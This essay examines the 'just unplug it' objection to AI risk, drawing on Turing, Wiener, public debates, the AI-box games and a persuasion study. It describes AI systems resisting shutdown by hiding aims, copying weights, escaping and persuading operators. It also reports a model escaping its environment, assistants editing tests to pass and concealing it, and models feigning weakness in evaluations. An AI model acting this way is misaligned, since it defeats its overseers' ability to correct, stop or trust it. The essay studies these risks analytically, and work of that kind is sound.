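# "Just unplug it": the off-switch objection to AI risk and the replies to it

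## What does "just unplug it" claim, and how old is the idea?

The Unplug objection is the claim that a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is no great threat because people could switch it off. People raise it, usually in one sentence, against warnings that range from AI systems breaking into other people's computers to AI systems killing everyone. A 2016 post on the blog Conscious Entities describes a colleague of the blogger who held that computers would never be dangerous because if they got cheeky "you could just pull the plug out". Ten years later, in *If A.I. starts to go off the rails*, Ross Reynolds (2026) asked whether we can't "just unplug the computer". People who share the worry often give the Cleverness reply, which is that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, would foresee the attempt and defeat it.

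The objection is appealing for good reason, since computers need electricity and a person can cut it. However capable the software, its chips stop working without current. People already rely on this when they hold down the power button to shut off a frozen laptop. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable." He added that many things require a physical presence, which software lacks, and that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far.

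### What there is to switch off

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic process called training sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the program's output scores well on some measure. The weights are kept in a file that anyone with access can copy, send or store. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto computers with enough memory and suitable chips, and starts the program.

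Each running copy of a model is called an instance. A popular model runs as a great many instances at once, mostly in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. Ending one instance doesn't affect the others or the weights. A power cut erases the instance's working memory, but the weights remain on disk, and starting a new instance from them is routine.

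An AI agent takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, while a simple chatbot only answers. Agents complicate the off-switch objection because unplugging one does not undo its effects on other machines. For example, it may have changed a password on another company's server or scheduled a program to start at midnight.

A misaligned system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. For example, a sales program that has learned to raise revenue by lying to customers is misaligned if its owners wanted honest sales. A system that does exactly what a criminal asks can also be dangerous, and the question of whether people could switch it off arises there too.

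### Three meanings of "off"

With these terms in hand, "switch it off" turns out to cover three different acts.

Taken literally, "unplugging" an AI means cutting power to a machine, which stops every instance on that machine at once. This needs a person in the building or someone with remote control of the power supply.

Unplugging can also mean ending a service. The company that runs a model stops giving it computing power, and customers get an error message. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, that whoever deployed an agent can deny it the computing power it needs. The company still has the model's weights on its disks and could restart the service within the day.

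In its most demanding sense, "unplug it" means making sure that nobody ever runs the model's weights again. The blog post *Just switch it off* uses the phrase this way, defining switching off as deleting the weights. Deleting one copy is quick, but deleting every copy is harder if the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them.

What "unplug it" has to mean depends on the danger. If a single agent misbehaves on one company's server, cutting the power is enough. If a model is misaligned in every instance because the fault lies in its weights, people would have to end all the instances and leave the weights unused, at least until someone had corrected the fault. Much of the objection's appeal comes from how easy it is to cut power to a machine, but it answers the gravest warnings only if people can carry out the hardest of these three acts.

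### Four steps that must all succeed

Spelled out, the objection predicts that people would get through four steps:

1. They notice the danger.
2. They decide to stop the system.
3. They reach every running copy.
4. They keep it off.

Someone has to notice a problem before they can switch a system off, and a misaligned system may look like a useful one for a long time. Two of Hall's interviewees, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, named better monitoring as the key to catching incidents early. Particular people then have to decide whether to stop the system, and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out to Hall that they may have to act before they have all the information. They also have to accept what operators, customers and the public lose when a system is shut down. Conscious Entities gave the standard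 example in answer to the colleague with the plug: if the computer runs air traffic control, somebody has to land the planes with pencil and paper. The same post added that back-up systems and manual controls can bring such a risk within reasonable bounds.

Reaching every copy of a model is hard unless it runs only in one company's data centre. Papernot imagined someone using AI to spread a worm, a self-replicating malicious program, so that defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device. Keeping the system off requires that nobody with the weights restarts it, whether through carelessness, for profit or because they believe the problem has gone away.

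The chance of a successful shutdown is the chance that people notice the problem, times the chance that they decide to stop the system once they have noticed, and so on for the remaining steps. If each of the four steps had a nine-in-ten chance, given success at the earlier ones, the shutdown would succeed about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and they are somewhat unfair to the objection, because people who miss a warning on Monday may catch it on Tuesday, and stopping nine copies in ten may prevent most of the harm. How much second attempts help depends on whether the harm is slow enough, and reversible enough, to leave time for them.

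An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown could interfere at each step. It could behave well whenever people were watching, so that they noticed nothing. It could argue against stopping, or make itself too useful to lose. It could copy its weights to computers outside its operators' control, or leave behind a program that restarts it. In a fable on the blog Conscious Entities, an automatic paper clip factory loses thousands of units because its owners keep shutting it down for checks. The system traces the interruptions to a few weak spots in its supply wiring, which are the switches, and routes around them until only smashing the machinery will stop it. In another version, it organises the work so that any stoppage would be a catastrophe, and makes sure the owners know. The blogger conceded that this might be a bit fanciful.

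The fable depends on an AI with a shutdown incentive, a reason arising from its goals to prevent its own shutdown. But each of the four steps can also fail without one. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, complained in the AFP explainer that talk of kill switches feeds the misleading idea that the greatest risk is an AI with a will of its own. He considered people's growing dependence on these systems a more concrete risk. If he is right, the step most likely to fail is the decision to stop, and it can fail even if the machine is neither clever nor hostile.

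### Turing, Brown and Wiener

The fear behind the objection is older than the electronic computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of about 150 years of writing on evolving machines, found that the most prominent theme was the displacement of humans as the dominant intelligent species. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler suggested in his essay "Darwin Among the Machines" that people might become servants to machines, and his novel *Erewhon* (1872) dealt with machine control.

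The idea of controlling a thinking machine by turning off its power goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science. He raised it in "Can digital computers think?", a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing Archive's catalogue entry for the typescript. Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and he asked where that would leave us. Even if people managed to keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought it would be a deep humiliation for humankind.

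In this remark, Turing granted for the sake of argument that the switch might work, and moved on to what interested him, the blow to human pride. He was neither defending the plug nor attacking it. He called the danger remote, "but not astronomically remote". He went further in another talk of about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", saying that machines would not die, that they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He did not explain what would have happened to the power switch by then. Scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant as a joke.

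Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer", published three years later, describes a failed attempt to switch off a machine. It first appeared in his collection *Angels and Spaceships* in September 1954, according to Telltale Books' *Answer*. An engineer named Dwar Ev throws a switch that joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine. A colleague asks the first question, whether there is a God, and the machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God." In the ending, reprinted on the web page *favourite relevant sf short story*, Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

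This is close to a pure form of the Cleverness reply, except that the machine wins by power and doesn't need to outwit anyone. Brown gave no reason why a machine that has existed for a few seconds should care about staying on, so readers supply the motive themselves. The story has no value as evidence, but it made the futile lunge for the switch a lasting image.

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the first careful argument among these early texts. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), began with the view, which he attributed to "the man in the street", that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, so its operation stays "at any time open to human interference". Wiener rejected this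 view entirely and thought it led people to dismiss the dangers.

Wiener argued that machines may outdo people at a task "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence", simply because they act faster and more precisely. People may then understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. He compared the operator to a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time the senses report trouble. An operator who is able to stop a machine also needs the information to decide when to do so, and without it "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Turing had spoken of cutting the power at strategic moments, but on Wiener's argument someone must first recognise those moments.

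Wiener gave two illustrations. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns, and he would have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops it. In the second, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is the more telling example because it has no wish to survive, it cannot defend its switch, and six months is enough time for a person to act. The owner fails because he doesn't know he should stop production. Wiener concluded that where an action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want.

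His evidence for machines escaping their makers was weaker. He cited checkers programs that could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, and concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. But a programmer who loses at checkers can still turn off the computer. The example supports the narrower point that a machine's maker may be unable to predict its moves, which makes it harder to notice trouble in time.

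By 2016 technical researchers were working on the question. A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, prompted the Conscious Entities post. The paper was about whether designers can build learning systems that do not treat an interruption as a loss of reward.

### The question returns in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its closed environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. A kill switch, in this debate, is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, whether technical, organisational or legal.

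The topic reached the front pages in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress in frontier AI, and his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him. By Monday 14 September Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had suggested that kill switches might have to be mandatory. The same day Craig Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for one. The title quotes a warning about superintelligences "created in the US", which a British switch would presumably not reach. President Donald Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax.

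The specialists whom journalists consulted that autumn mostly described practical obstacles to shutting AI down, and said little about machines too clever to unplug. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole, so the image of a single button is misleading. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Papernot feared that in a shutdown legitimate uses would "grind to a stop" along with the dangerous one. IT Brew mentioned only in passing that an agent able to escape its bounds might also disable its kill switch. The analyst Ray Wang perhaps summarised the position most fairly when he told IT Brew that "you should be able to turn something off" but that "it's not easy to do".

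The popular version of the question is still much the same. Reynolds was writing about a *New Yorker* cover on which a man in a lab coat pulls hard at a plug and cannot get it out of the wall, the same joke as Brown's but without the lightning. Lawyers have begun to ask more specific questions. Later in October, Kevin Frazier (2026) observed in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified.

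## What do the two sides say when the objection is raised?

Most people encounter the Unplug objection in conversation, as a quip that gets a quick answer or none. Eight exchanges between 2016 and 2026 show what people on each side said when someone raised it and, in one case, what they discussed when nobody did. In each exchange, somebody could have mentioned three things: a reason for the AI to avoid being switched off, the number of copies that people would have to stop, and what people would lose by stopping them.

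### The power cord and the box

In 2016 *WIRED* published a conversation between President Barack Obama, Joi Ito of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the magazine's Scott Dadich. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, reprinted the part in which Dadich raised the fear, held by people such as Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AI could outpace our understanding of it. Obama thought specialised systems were the more immediate concern. He imagined an algorithm whose only job was to get the nuclear codes, and said his national security team should worry less, for now, about machines taking over the world than about hostile people breaking into systems.

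Ito mostly agreed with Obama, saying that general AI would first need a dozen or two breakthroughs and that one could monitor when they were likely to happen. "And you just have to have somebody close to the power cord," Obama added, laughing. When you see it about to happen, he said, "you gotta yank that electricity out of the wall, man." Ito didn't address the suggestion and said instead that the important thing was to find people who want to use AI for good, and to help them.

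Obama was joking, but his version of the objection is better than the bare one because it requires somebody to see the danger coming. Ito had just given a reason to think somebody would. Wiener worried that the operator would learn of the danger too late, but a dozen breakthroughs made in the open would give a good deal of warning, if people recognized them as warnings at the time.

Dadich then asked about an arms race. Obama said the United States would like to tell other countries that it will restrain itself if they do the same, but that Russia, China and Iran don't always share its values. He was talking about cybersecurity as much as AI. The same argument would give a president a reason to keep an AI running for as long as rivals kept theirs running, but nobody in the conversation connected it to the earlier remark about unplugging.

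The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had been more confident than Obama. At the end of the 2018 debate in a yearly public series he hosts in New York, he told the audience he had said in public that he was not afraid of AI, because if it got out of hand he would just unplug it, "or, since this is America, I can just shoot it" (American Museum of Natural History, transcript of the *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, 2018). He said he'd had an epiphany two days before the debate.

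Tyson had been listening to a podcast whose host, the author Sam Harris, put Tyson's remark to a guest who worked on AI. Tyson had forgotten the guest's name, but it was probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, whose conversation with Harris appeared that month in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). As Tyson retold it, people imagine keeping a powerful AI in a box, away from the internet and the economy, and the guest answered that "it gets out of the box every time". Tyson concluded that a machine smarter than he is, which understood what he felt and wanted, could find an argument that would convince him to let it out. He didn't think he needed to know what the argument would be, just as chimps that had agreed to stay out of a room would not foresee people luring them in with a banana.

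Tyson reported that the Cleverness reply changed his mind. But he had planned to cut the power, whereas the guest was talking about keeping a machine isolated. A person at the plug doesn't have to win an argument with the machine or even listen to it, so the reply applies to unplugging only if the AI can talk that person into leaving the plug alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has argued that it could. Tyson also never asked why the AI would want to get out. In the chimp story the people's motive is already given, since they have come to catch a chimp.

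His five panellists had no chance to respond, since he was closing the event. Earlier, an audience member had asked them whether it is murder to pull the plug on an AI that tries to kill you. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, said the law already lets the police stop a human who comes to murder you. He added that "one consciousness, one vote" could not work, since a program could make a trillion clones of itself and have them all vote. He mentioned copies only as a problem for elections, and neither he nor the questioner raised the possibility that pulling the plug might not work.

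Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, gave the most substantial reason for calm that evening. She argued that robots are not going to hurt people, because if they did, owners would scrap them or send them back, or somebody would sue. In her view, businesses have their own reasons to get rid of a dangerous product, so no one needs to rush to switch it off. That may well be true of a vacuum cleaner, whose faults are visible and whose owner can do without it for a week, but the argument is weaker for a product that harms people who never bought it.

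### "Just turn the computer off, bro"

The bluntest wording of the objection, "Just turn the computer off, bro", appears in an April 2023 forum post, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*. The post mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Skeptic* magazine founder Michael Shermer, and the economics blogger Noah Smith nearby, but that is not enough to attribute the phrase to any of them. According to the post, all three had objected that it was inconceivable for a hostile AI to end the human race. A commenter complained that Aaronson had instead asked for a specific scenario in which GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, then the next models expected from OpenAI, would kill everybody. Someone who asks for a scenario may accept a good one, whereas someone who says "turn it off" claims to have an answer to every scenario.

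The post does describe a scenario, one that involves no exotic technology. An AI company comes to rely on an AI adviser that it does not really understand. The adviser delivers steady advances while secretly breaking into rival developers and installing copies of itself in their best systems. Companies that become alarmed and shut their adviser down fall behind their competitors. After automation has spread through economies and armies for some years, the AI controls what human experts see on the screens they rely on. The title refers to this last step, because the Stuxnet worm fed false information to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear site.

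In this story the off switch works, but companies that use it lose business to those that don't, so the author has addressed the cost of stopping as well as the problem of copies. The author doesn't explain the AI's motive, because the story begins with an AI that already wants to disempower humanity. One commenter called this the weak point, arguing that such an AI would have no overwhelming motive to kill people. Another thought the scenario conceded the argument to the sceptics, because if catastrophe requires robot factories, killer drones and virus laboratories, people can guard those or use well-behaved AI systems to stop the bad one. The same commenter granted that this fails if an AI is so persuasive that no human control lasts, which brings the dispute back to how clever the AI is.

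### The question at the Foreign Office

Also in 2023, the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office invited a forum author to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI. The author wrote afterwards that one of the officials' main questions was whether they could just unplug a system that became too dangerous. The author first thought of the usual technical reply, that a system will often do better at its task if it prevents its operator from shutting it down. But the conversation focused on what makes any system hard to stop, whether or not it is an AI. The author was glad of this and regarded a system's motive for resisting shutdown as a separate question.

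On this account, six properties can make a system hard to stop. It may gain power faster than people can react. People may not notice its power or its harmful goals. It may have enough redundancy that no single failure stops it. Other things may depend on it. It may be able to defend itself, with anything from weapons and hacking to legal protection. It may also spread.

Several of these do not require the machine to be clever. Software engineers already design services to keep running if somebody cuts the power to some of the computers, by accident or on purpose. The author expected dependence to cause the first real trouble. Anyone who makes a living from a system, or enjoys it, has some reason to oppose its removal, and the author thought emotional attachment to AI systems might create as much of this opposition as money. The author also raised the question of who "we" are when we decide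 to unplug something, but mostly left it open.

The officials were receptive, by the author's own account, but they could have pressed harder on motive, which the conversation set aside. If the system never works against the people stopping it, redundancy and dependence are problems of planning and budgets. Governments handle comparable problems when they close a bank or ground a type of aircraft, though not always smoothly. Defence and replication are different, because a system does not fight back or spread unless somebody built it to or it has developed a reason of its own. So even if motive is a separate question, it determines how bad some of the six properties are.

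### Company revenue, then escape

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their answer on the book's website, under the heading *Can we just pull the plug?*, begins by saying that switching off a phone does nothing to a model in a company's data centre, and that it is "hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams".

The website next criticizes how companies have behaved so far. It says that when they observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, either that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived. The website gives the Cleverness reply only after this complaint, arguing that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could escape. By the time the operators noticed, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet,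 have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or be running smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

This is the clearest counterexample to the charge that defenders of the worry skip the practical questions, since it discusses cost first and copies within a few paragraphs. But both points have weaknesses. The copies exist only if the AI has escaped, so a reader who doubts the escape has no reason to worry about copies unless somebody has published the weights. And someone who dismisses an incident isn't necessarily refusing to give up revenue, since some of those tests may really have been contrived.

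The website says such an AI would have "a strong incentive" to bide its time but doesn't explain the incentive. Its two writers do take up the subject elsewhere. The description of *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), their episode of Harris's podcast Making Sense, lists the possibility of AI developing survival instincts among the topics.

### A debate without the plug

In March 2026, Soares and Tyson shared a stage with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and four academics at Tyson's next debate on AI and its dangers. According to the transcript of the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), nobody proposed unplugging anything. Schmidt came closest, saying that a superintelligence could be "contained", that other AI systems would control it, and that people should stop and regulate any AI that human values had not shaped. He also predicted that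 by 2030 everyone would have an AI assistant, and "you can turn it off if you don't like it". Nobody disputed this, and there was little to dispute, because a personal assistant under its owner's control is something one person can stop.

The panel argued about whether AI systems have aims. Schmidt held that a language model "doesn't set its own objective function" and that people give it its goals. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, saw no goal-directed behaviour in current systems. Soares thought current systems already showed it. He said that a coding assistant asked to write a program that passes certain tests will sometimes edit the tests to make them easier, and that if the user objects, it may do so again and hide it a little better. (The transcript credits this passage to Schmidt, but the argument is evidently Soares's.) None of them went on to ask whether a system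 with such aims would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

In the same passage, Soares recalled how people used to assure him that nobody would be dumb enough to put a dangerous AI on the internet, and later that nobody would be dumb enough to train one to run autonomously. He now thinks things go wrong largely because "people just rush to do the craziest stuff". Tyson was converted by the argument that an AI could talk its way out of a box, but in Soares's account people never put it in one.

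Schmidt and Soares also disagreed about what the world would lose by halting development. Schmidt said that a law against larger models would stop all progress. Soares answered, in effect, that the world would lose much less, because people could keep self-driving cars and AI drug discovery and give up only the race towards ever smarter systems that nobody understands. He thought this would be easier than nuclear arms control.

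Tyson, who again spoke last, sided with Soares and called for a treaty under which no one builds that kind of AI. His views have shifted over time. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reported that he dismissed the idea of mechanised AI overlords in a talk at the Rev 4 conference, some time after his 2018 epiphany. By 2026 he was relying on governments to agree in advance, and he didn't mention unplugging the AI.

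### Autumn 2026

The popular writers who took up the question that autumn covered more ground than the celebrities had. In *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan*, Kim Komando (2026) explained an AI's motive with Disney's Mickey Mouse version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the story Wiener had used. The broom doesn't hate anybody and an AI needn't either, she wrote, because "it just needs a goal". She cited laboratory tests in which some models interfered with their own shutdown. She also warned that Anthropic, some of whose researchers were raising the alarm, had a financial reason to make its AI sound powerful, because it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

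Reynolds put the question to four chatbots, ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, and had Claude merge their answers. The merged answer covers all three missing points in about a page. The new point about copies is that standard cloud software restarts programs automatically, so the AI might come back after a shutdown. The other two points are that switching off an AI becomes a standoff over the harm it would do once a society depends on the AI, and that an AI pursuing almost any goal does better if it stays running. Only two of the four original answers included a remedy. One was shutdown controls that the AI can't reach, and the other was training and tighter security. Chatbots' answers are weak evidence of what a chatbot would do, but they reflect what people have written, which suggests that none of these points is obscure.

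### Who raised what

The table adds to the exchanges above a 2019 online discussion in which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued about whether a machine would acquire a reason to stop people from switching it off. "Nobody" means no one in the exchange raised the point in connection with stopping an AI.

| Exchange | Motive | Copies | Stopping cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama and Ito, 2016 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though Obama spoke of mutual restraint between states |
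| Asimov debate, 2018 | Nobody | Nobody (Tegmark mentioned clones, about voting) | An audience member, as a moral question |
| LeCun and Russell, 2019 | Both, as the main subject | Not a main subject | Not a main subject |
| *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, 2023 | Author assumed it; a commenter challenged it | Author | Author |
| Foreign Office visit, 2023 | Author set it aside on purpose | Author | Author |
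| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, 2025 | Asserted without explanation | Yes, as a result of escape | Yes, as company revenue |
| Asimov debate, 2026 | Soares, Schmidt and Rush, about goals in general | Nobody | Soares and Schmidt, about halting development |
| Popular pieces, autumn 2026 | Komando; the chatbots' answers in Reynolds | The chatbots' answers | The chatbots' answers |

The charge that both sides skip these points fits the two conversations in which a famous person talked about pulling a plug. Ito changed the subject, and the reply that won Tyson over relied on intelligence alone. The charge is wrong about the considered answers in the forum post, at the Foreign Office and on the book's website, which covered copies and cost. Those three answers were weakest on motive, which each author assumed, left for later or asserted.

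Eight exchanges can show that both patterns exist, but not how common each is. They were hand-picked, all are in English, and some were included because a well-known person said something memorable, which favours jokes over careful statements. They also aren't independent, since Tyson hosted two of them and Yudkowsky or Soares took part in two and probably three. A "nobody" in the table means only silence in that one conversation, and Ito may have known that a model can run in many places at once. The people who answered in writing had chosen to discuss the question and had time to think, whereas Ito had to respond to a president's joke on the spot.

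## Is "it would be too clever for that" a good answer?

Some defenders of the Cleverness reply, which convinced Tyson, expect a superintelligence to disable the switch long before anyone tries to use it. Others expect the superintelligence to persuade the operator not to use the switch, or to hide its aims until switching it off no longer helps.

### Preparing, persuading, hiding

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the Cleverness reply in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in an article adapted from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that perhaps the most common response to the worry among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off", but that a superintelligence "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it". He added that people can no more switch it off than they can beat AlphaGo,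 the champion Go-playing program, just by putting stones on the right squares. In a shorter piece for *Scientific American*, he criticized the objection for treating superintelligent machines as "too stupid to think of that possibility".

Russell's reply depends on the AI acting first, so that the switch has stopped working, or stopped mattering, by the time somebody tries it. He didn't say what steps the AI would take, but he did give a motive. In his account, the system has no wish to live, but it knows it will fail at its objective if people switch it off.

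In Hinton's version, the AI needs no preparation. In October 2025 the comedian Jon Stewart asked him on a podcast whether people should be so afraid of something they can destroy by unplugging it. Hinton said yes, because an AI much smarter than people would be better than any person at persuasion and could "talk to the guy who's in charge of unplugging it" (transcript published by The Singju Post). He added that someone who wanted to invade the US Capitol could do it without going there, just by being good at persuasion. Hogg (2023) had reported much the same prediction from him in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*.

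Just before Stewart's question, Hinton pointed out that people can restore an AI from its saved weights. He could have given Stewart that answer, which doesn't require a clever machine, but he appealed to the AI's powers of persuasion instead.

Hinton's argument requires less of the AI than escaping from a box does. The AI only has to get someone to wait another day before switching it off, rather than get someone to do something forbidden.

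In the third version, nobody wants to pull the plug because nothing looks wrong. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that an AI would wait until it could escape, and that a superintelligent adversary would know its own weaknesses, and ours, better than we do. Hinton told Stewart that AI systems already pretend to be dumber than they are when people test them.

### The AI-box experiments

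Of the three, persuasion is the easiest to try out with human players, as Yudkowsky did in 2002. On his website, he introduces the game with a dialogue. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with one communication channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that a mind far above human level would convince them to let it out. The first insists that he could always say no, so they agree to act it out over text chat, with one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper.

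Yudkowsky played the AI in both sessions his page describes. The gatekeepers were Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and Yudkowsky had promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. The page implies that he got out both times, since he refuses to explain "how I did it". The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He wrote fuller rules afterwards and said he had followed the ones for the AI in both games.

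Under those rules the AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats, but may otherwise lie and manipulate. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. He may refuse for a bad reason or for no reason, and may drop out of character. But he has to keep talking for the full time, and Yudkowsky specifically ruled out turning away from the screen to listen to classical music for two hours. The gatekeeper also can't consult friends or arrange to destroy the AI's hardware if it argues for its freedom.

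A person at the plug could do those things. The game tests the claim Yudkowsky was disputing, that someone who has agreed to listen can hold out. It leaves out the option of ending the conversation by cutting the power. Other rules make things harder for the AI. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player describes designing nanobots for release into the atmosphere, which the gatekeeper's engineers checked. The player pointed out that in real life this would be an escape, but under the rules it doesn't count.

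Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because sceptics who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for the argument. That's a reasonable concern, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning argument would work outside the game. Some readers have guessed that the AI player argued that being released would make people take the danger more seriously, which a real AI in a box couldn't argue.

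Games between human players could understate or overstate how easily an AI would talk its way out. A superintelligence should be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but his gatekeepers released nothing dangerous and gave up $10 or $20 at most, so they had much less reason to hold out than a real guard would. His later policy was to play only people who wanted to contain advanced AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to let it out. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

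Later players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported two wins, the first as the gatekeeper and the second as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper let the AI out. People who win, or lose in a surprising way, are probably more likely to write about it, so we can't estimate from the published games how often gatekeepers give in. But the games are a reason not to be certain that no one could ever be persuaded to let the AI out.

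### How persuasive AI is now

There is much better evidence on persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody was told whether their partner was an AI or a human.

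The human persuaders had several advantages. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
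| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led by about four points. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but whether they were true mattered little, and people were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

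In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. A median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on giving.

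This is very different from persuading someone to leave a dangerous machine running. The participants had no duty to hold their position, didn't know they might be arguing with a machine, and had at most £1 to lose. An operator who has been warned about an AI would presumably be more suspicious, and a 13-point shift in opinion may not change their yes-or-no decision. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from the quantity of text, operators could remove much of that advantage by limiting how much the AI writes and how fast. Those limits might not work on a future system that persuades people with better arguments.

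However, an operator may work with an AI every day for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Operators may also depend on the AI for the facts they need to judge it, and the participants' failure to spot false claims suggests that operators might miss them too.

The AI's chance of avoiding shutdown depends heavily on how many people it has to persuade. Suppose it has an even chance of persuading each of five operators, independently. If any one of them can shut it down alone, it has to persuade all five, and its chance is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If all five have to agree before anyone shuts it down, it has to persuade only one, and its chance is about 97 per cent. Real colleagues hear the same arguments and influence each other, so the true figures would be less extreme. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game with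 a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have the time to run anything so complicated.

### What intelligence doesn't provide

Even an AI that could defeat its off switch might have no reason to. Russell points out that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. He uses the example to argue that intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, but by the same reasoning it doesn't bring a wish to resist shutdown either. That wish has to come from the AI's objective. Russell says it does, and whether he is right is a separate question from how clever the machine is.

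In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said there was no way to stop a superintelligence from getting rid of people if it wanted to, so researchers should work on preventing it from "ever wanting to". He compared today's AI to a tiger cub that will soon be strong enough to kill its owner. But zoos use cages to hold adult tigers that would kill their keepers, so his comparison works only if the AI can get out of the cage or persuade someone to open it.

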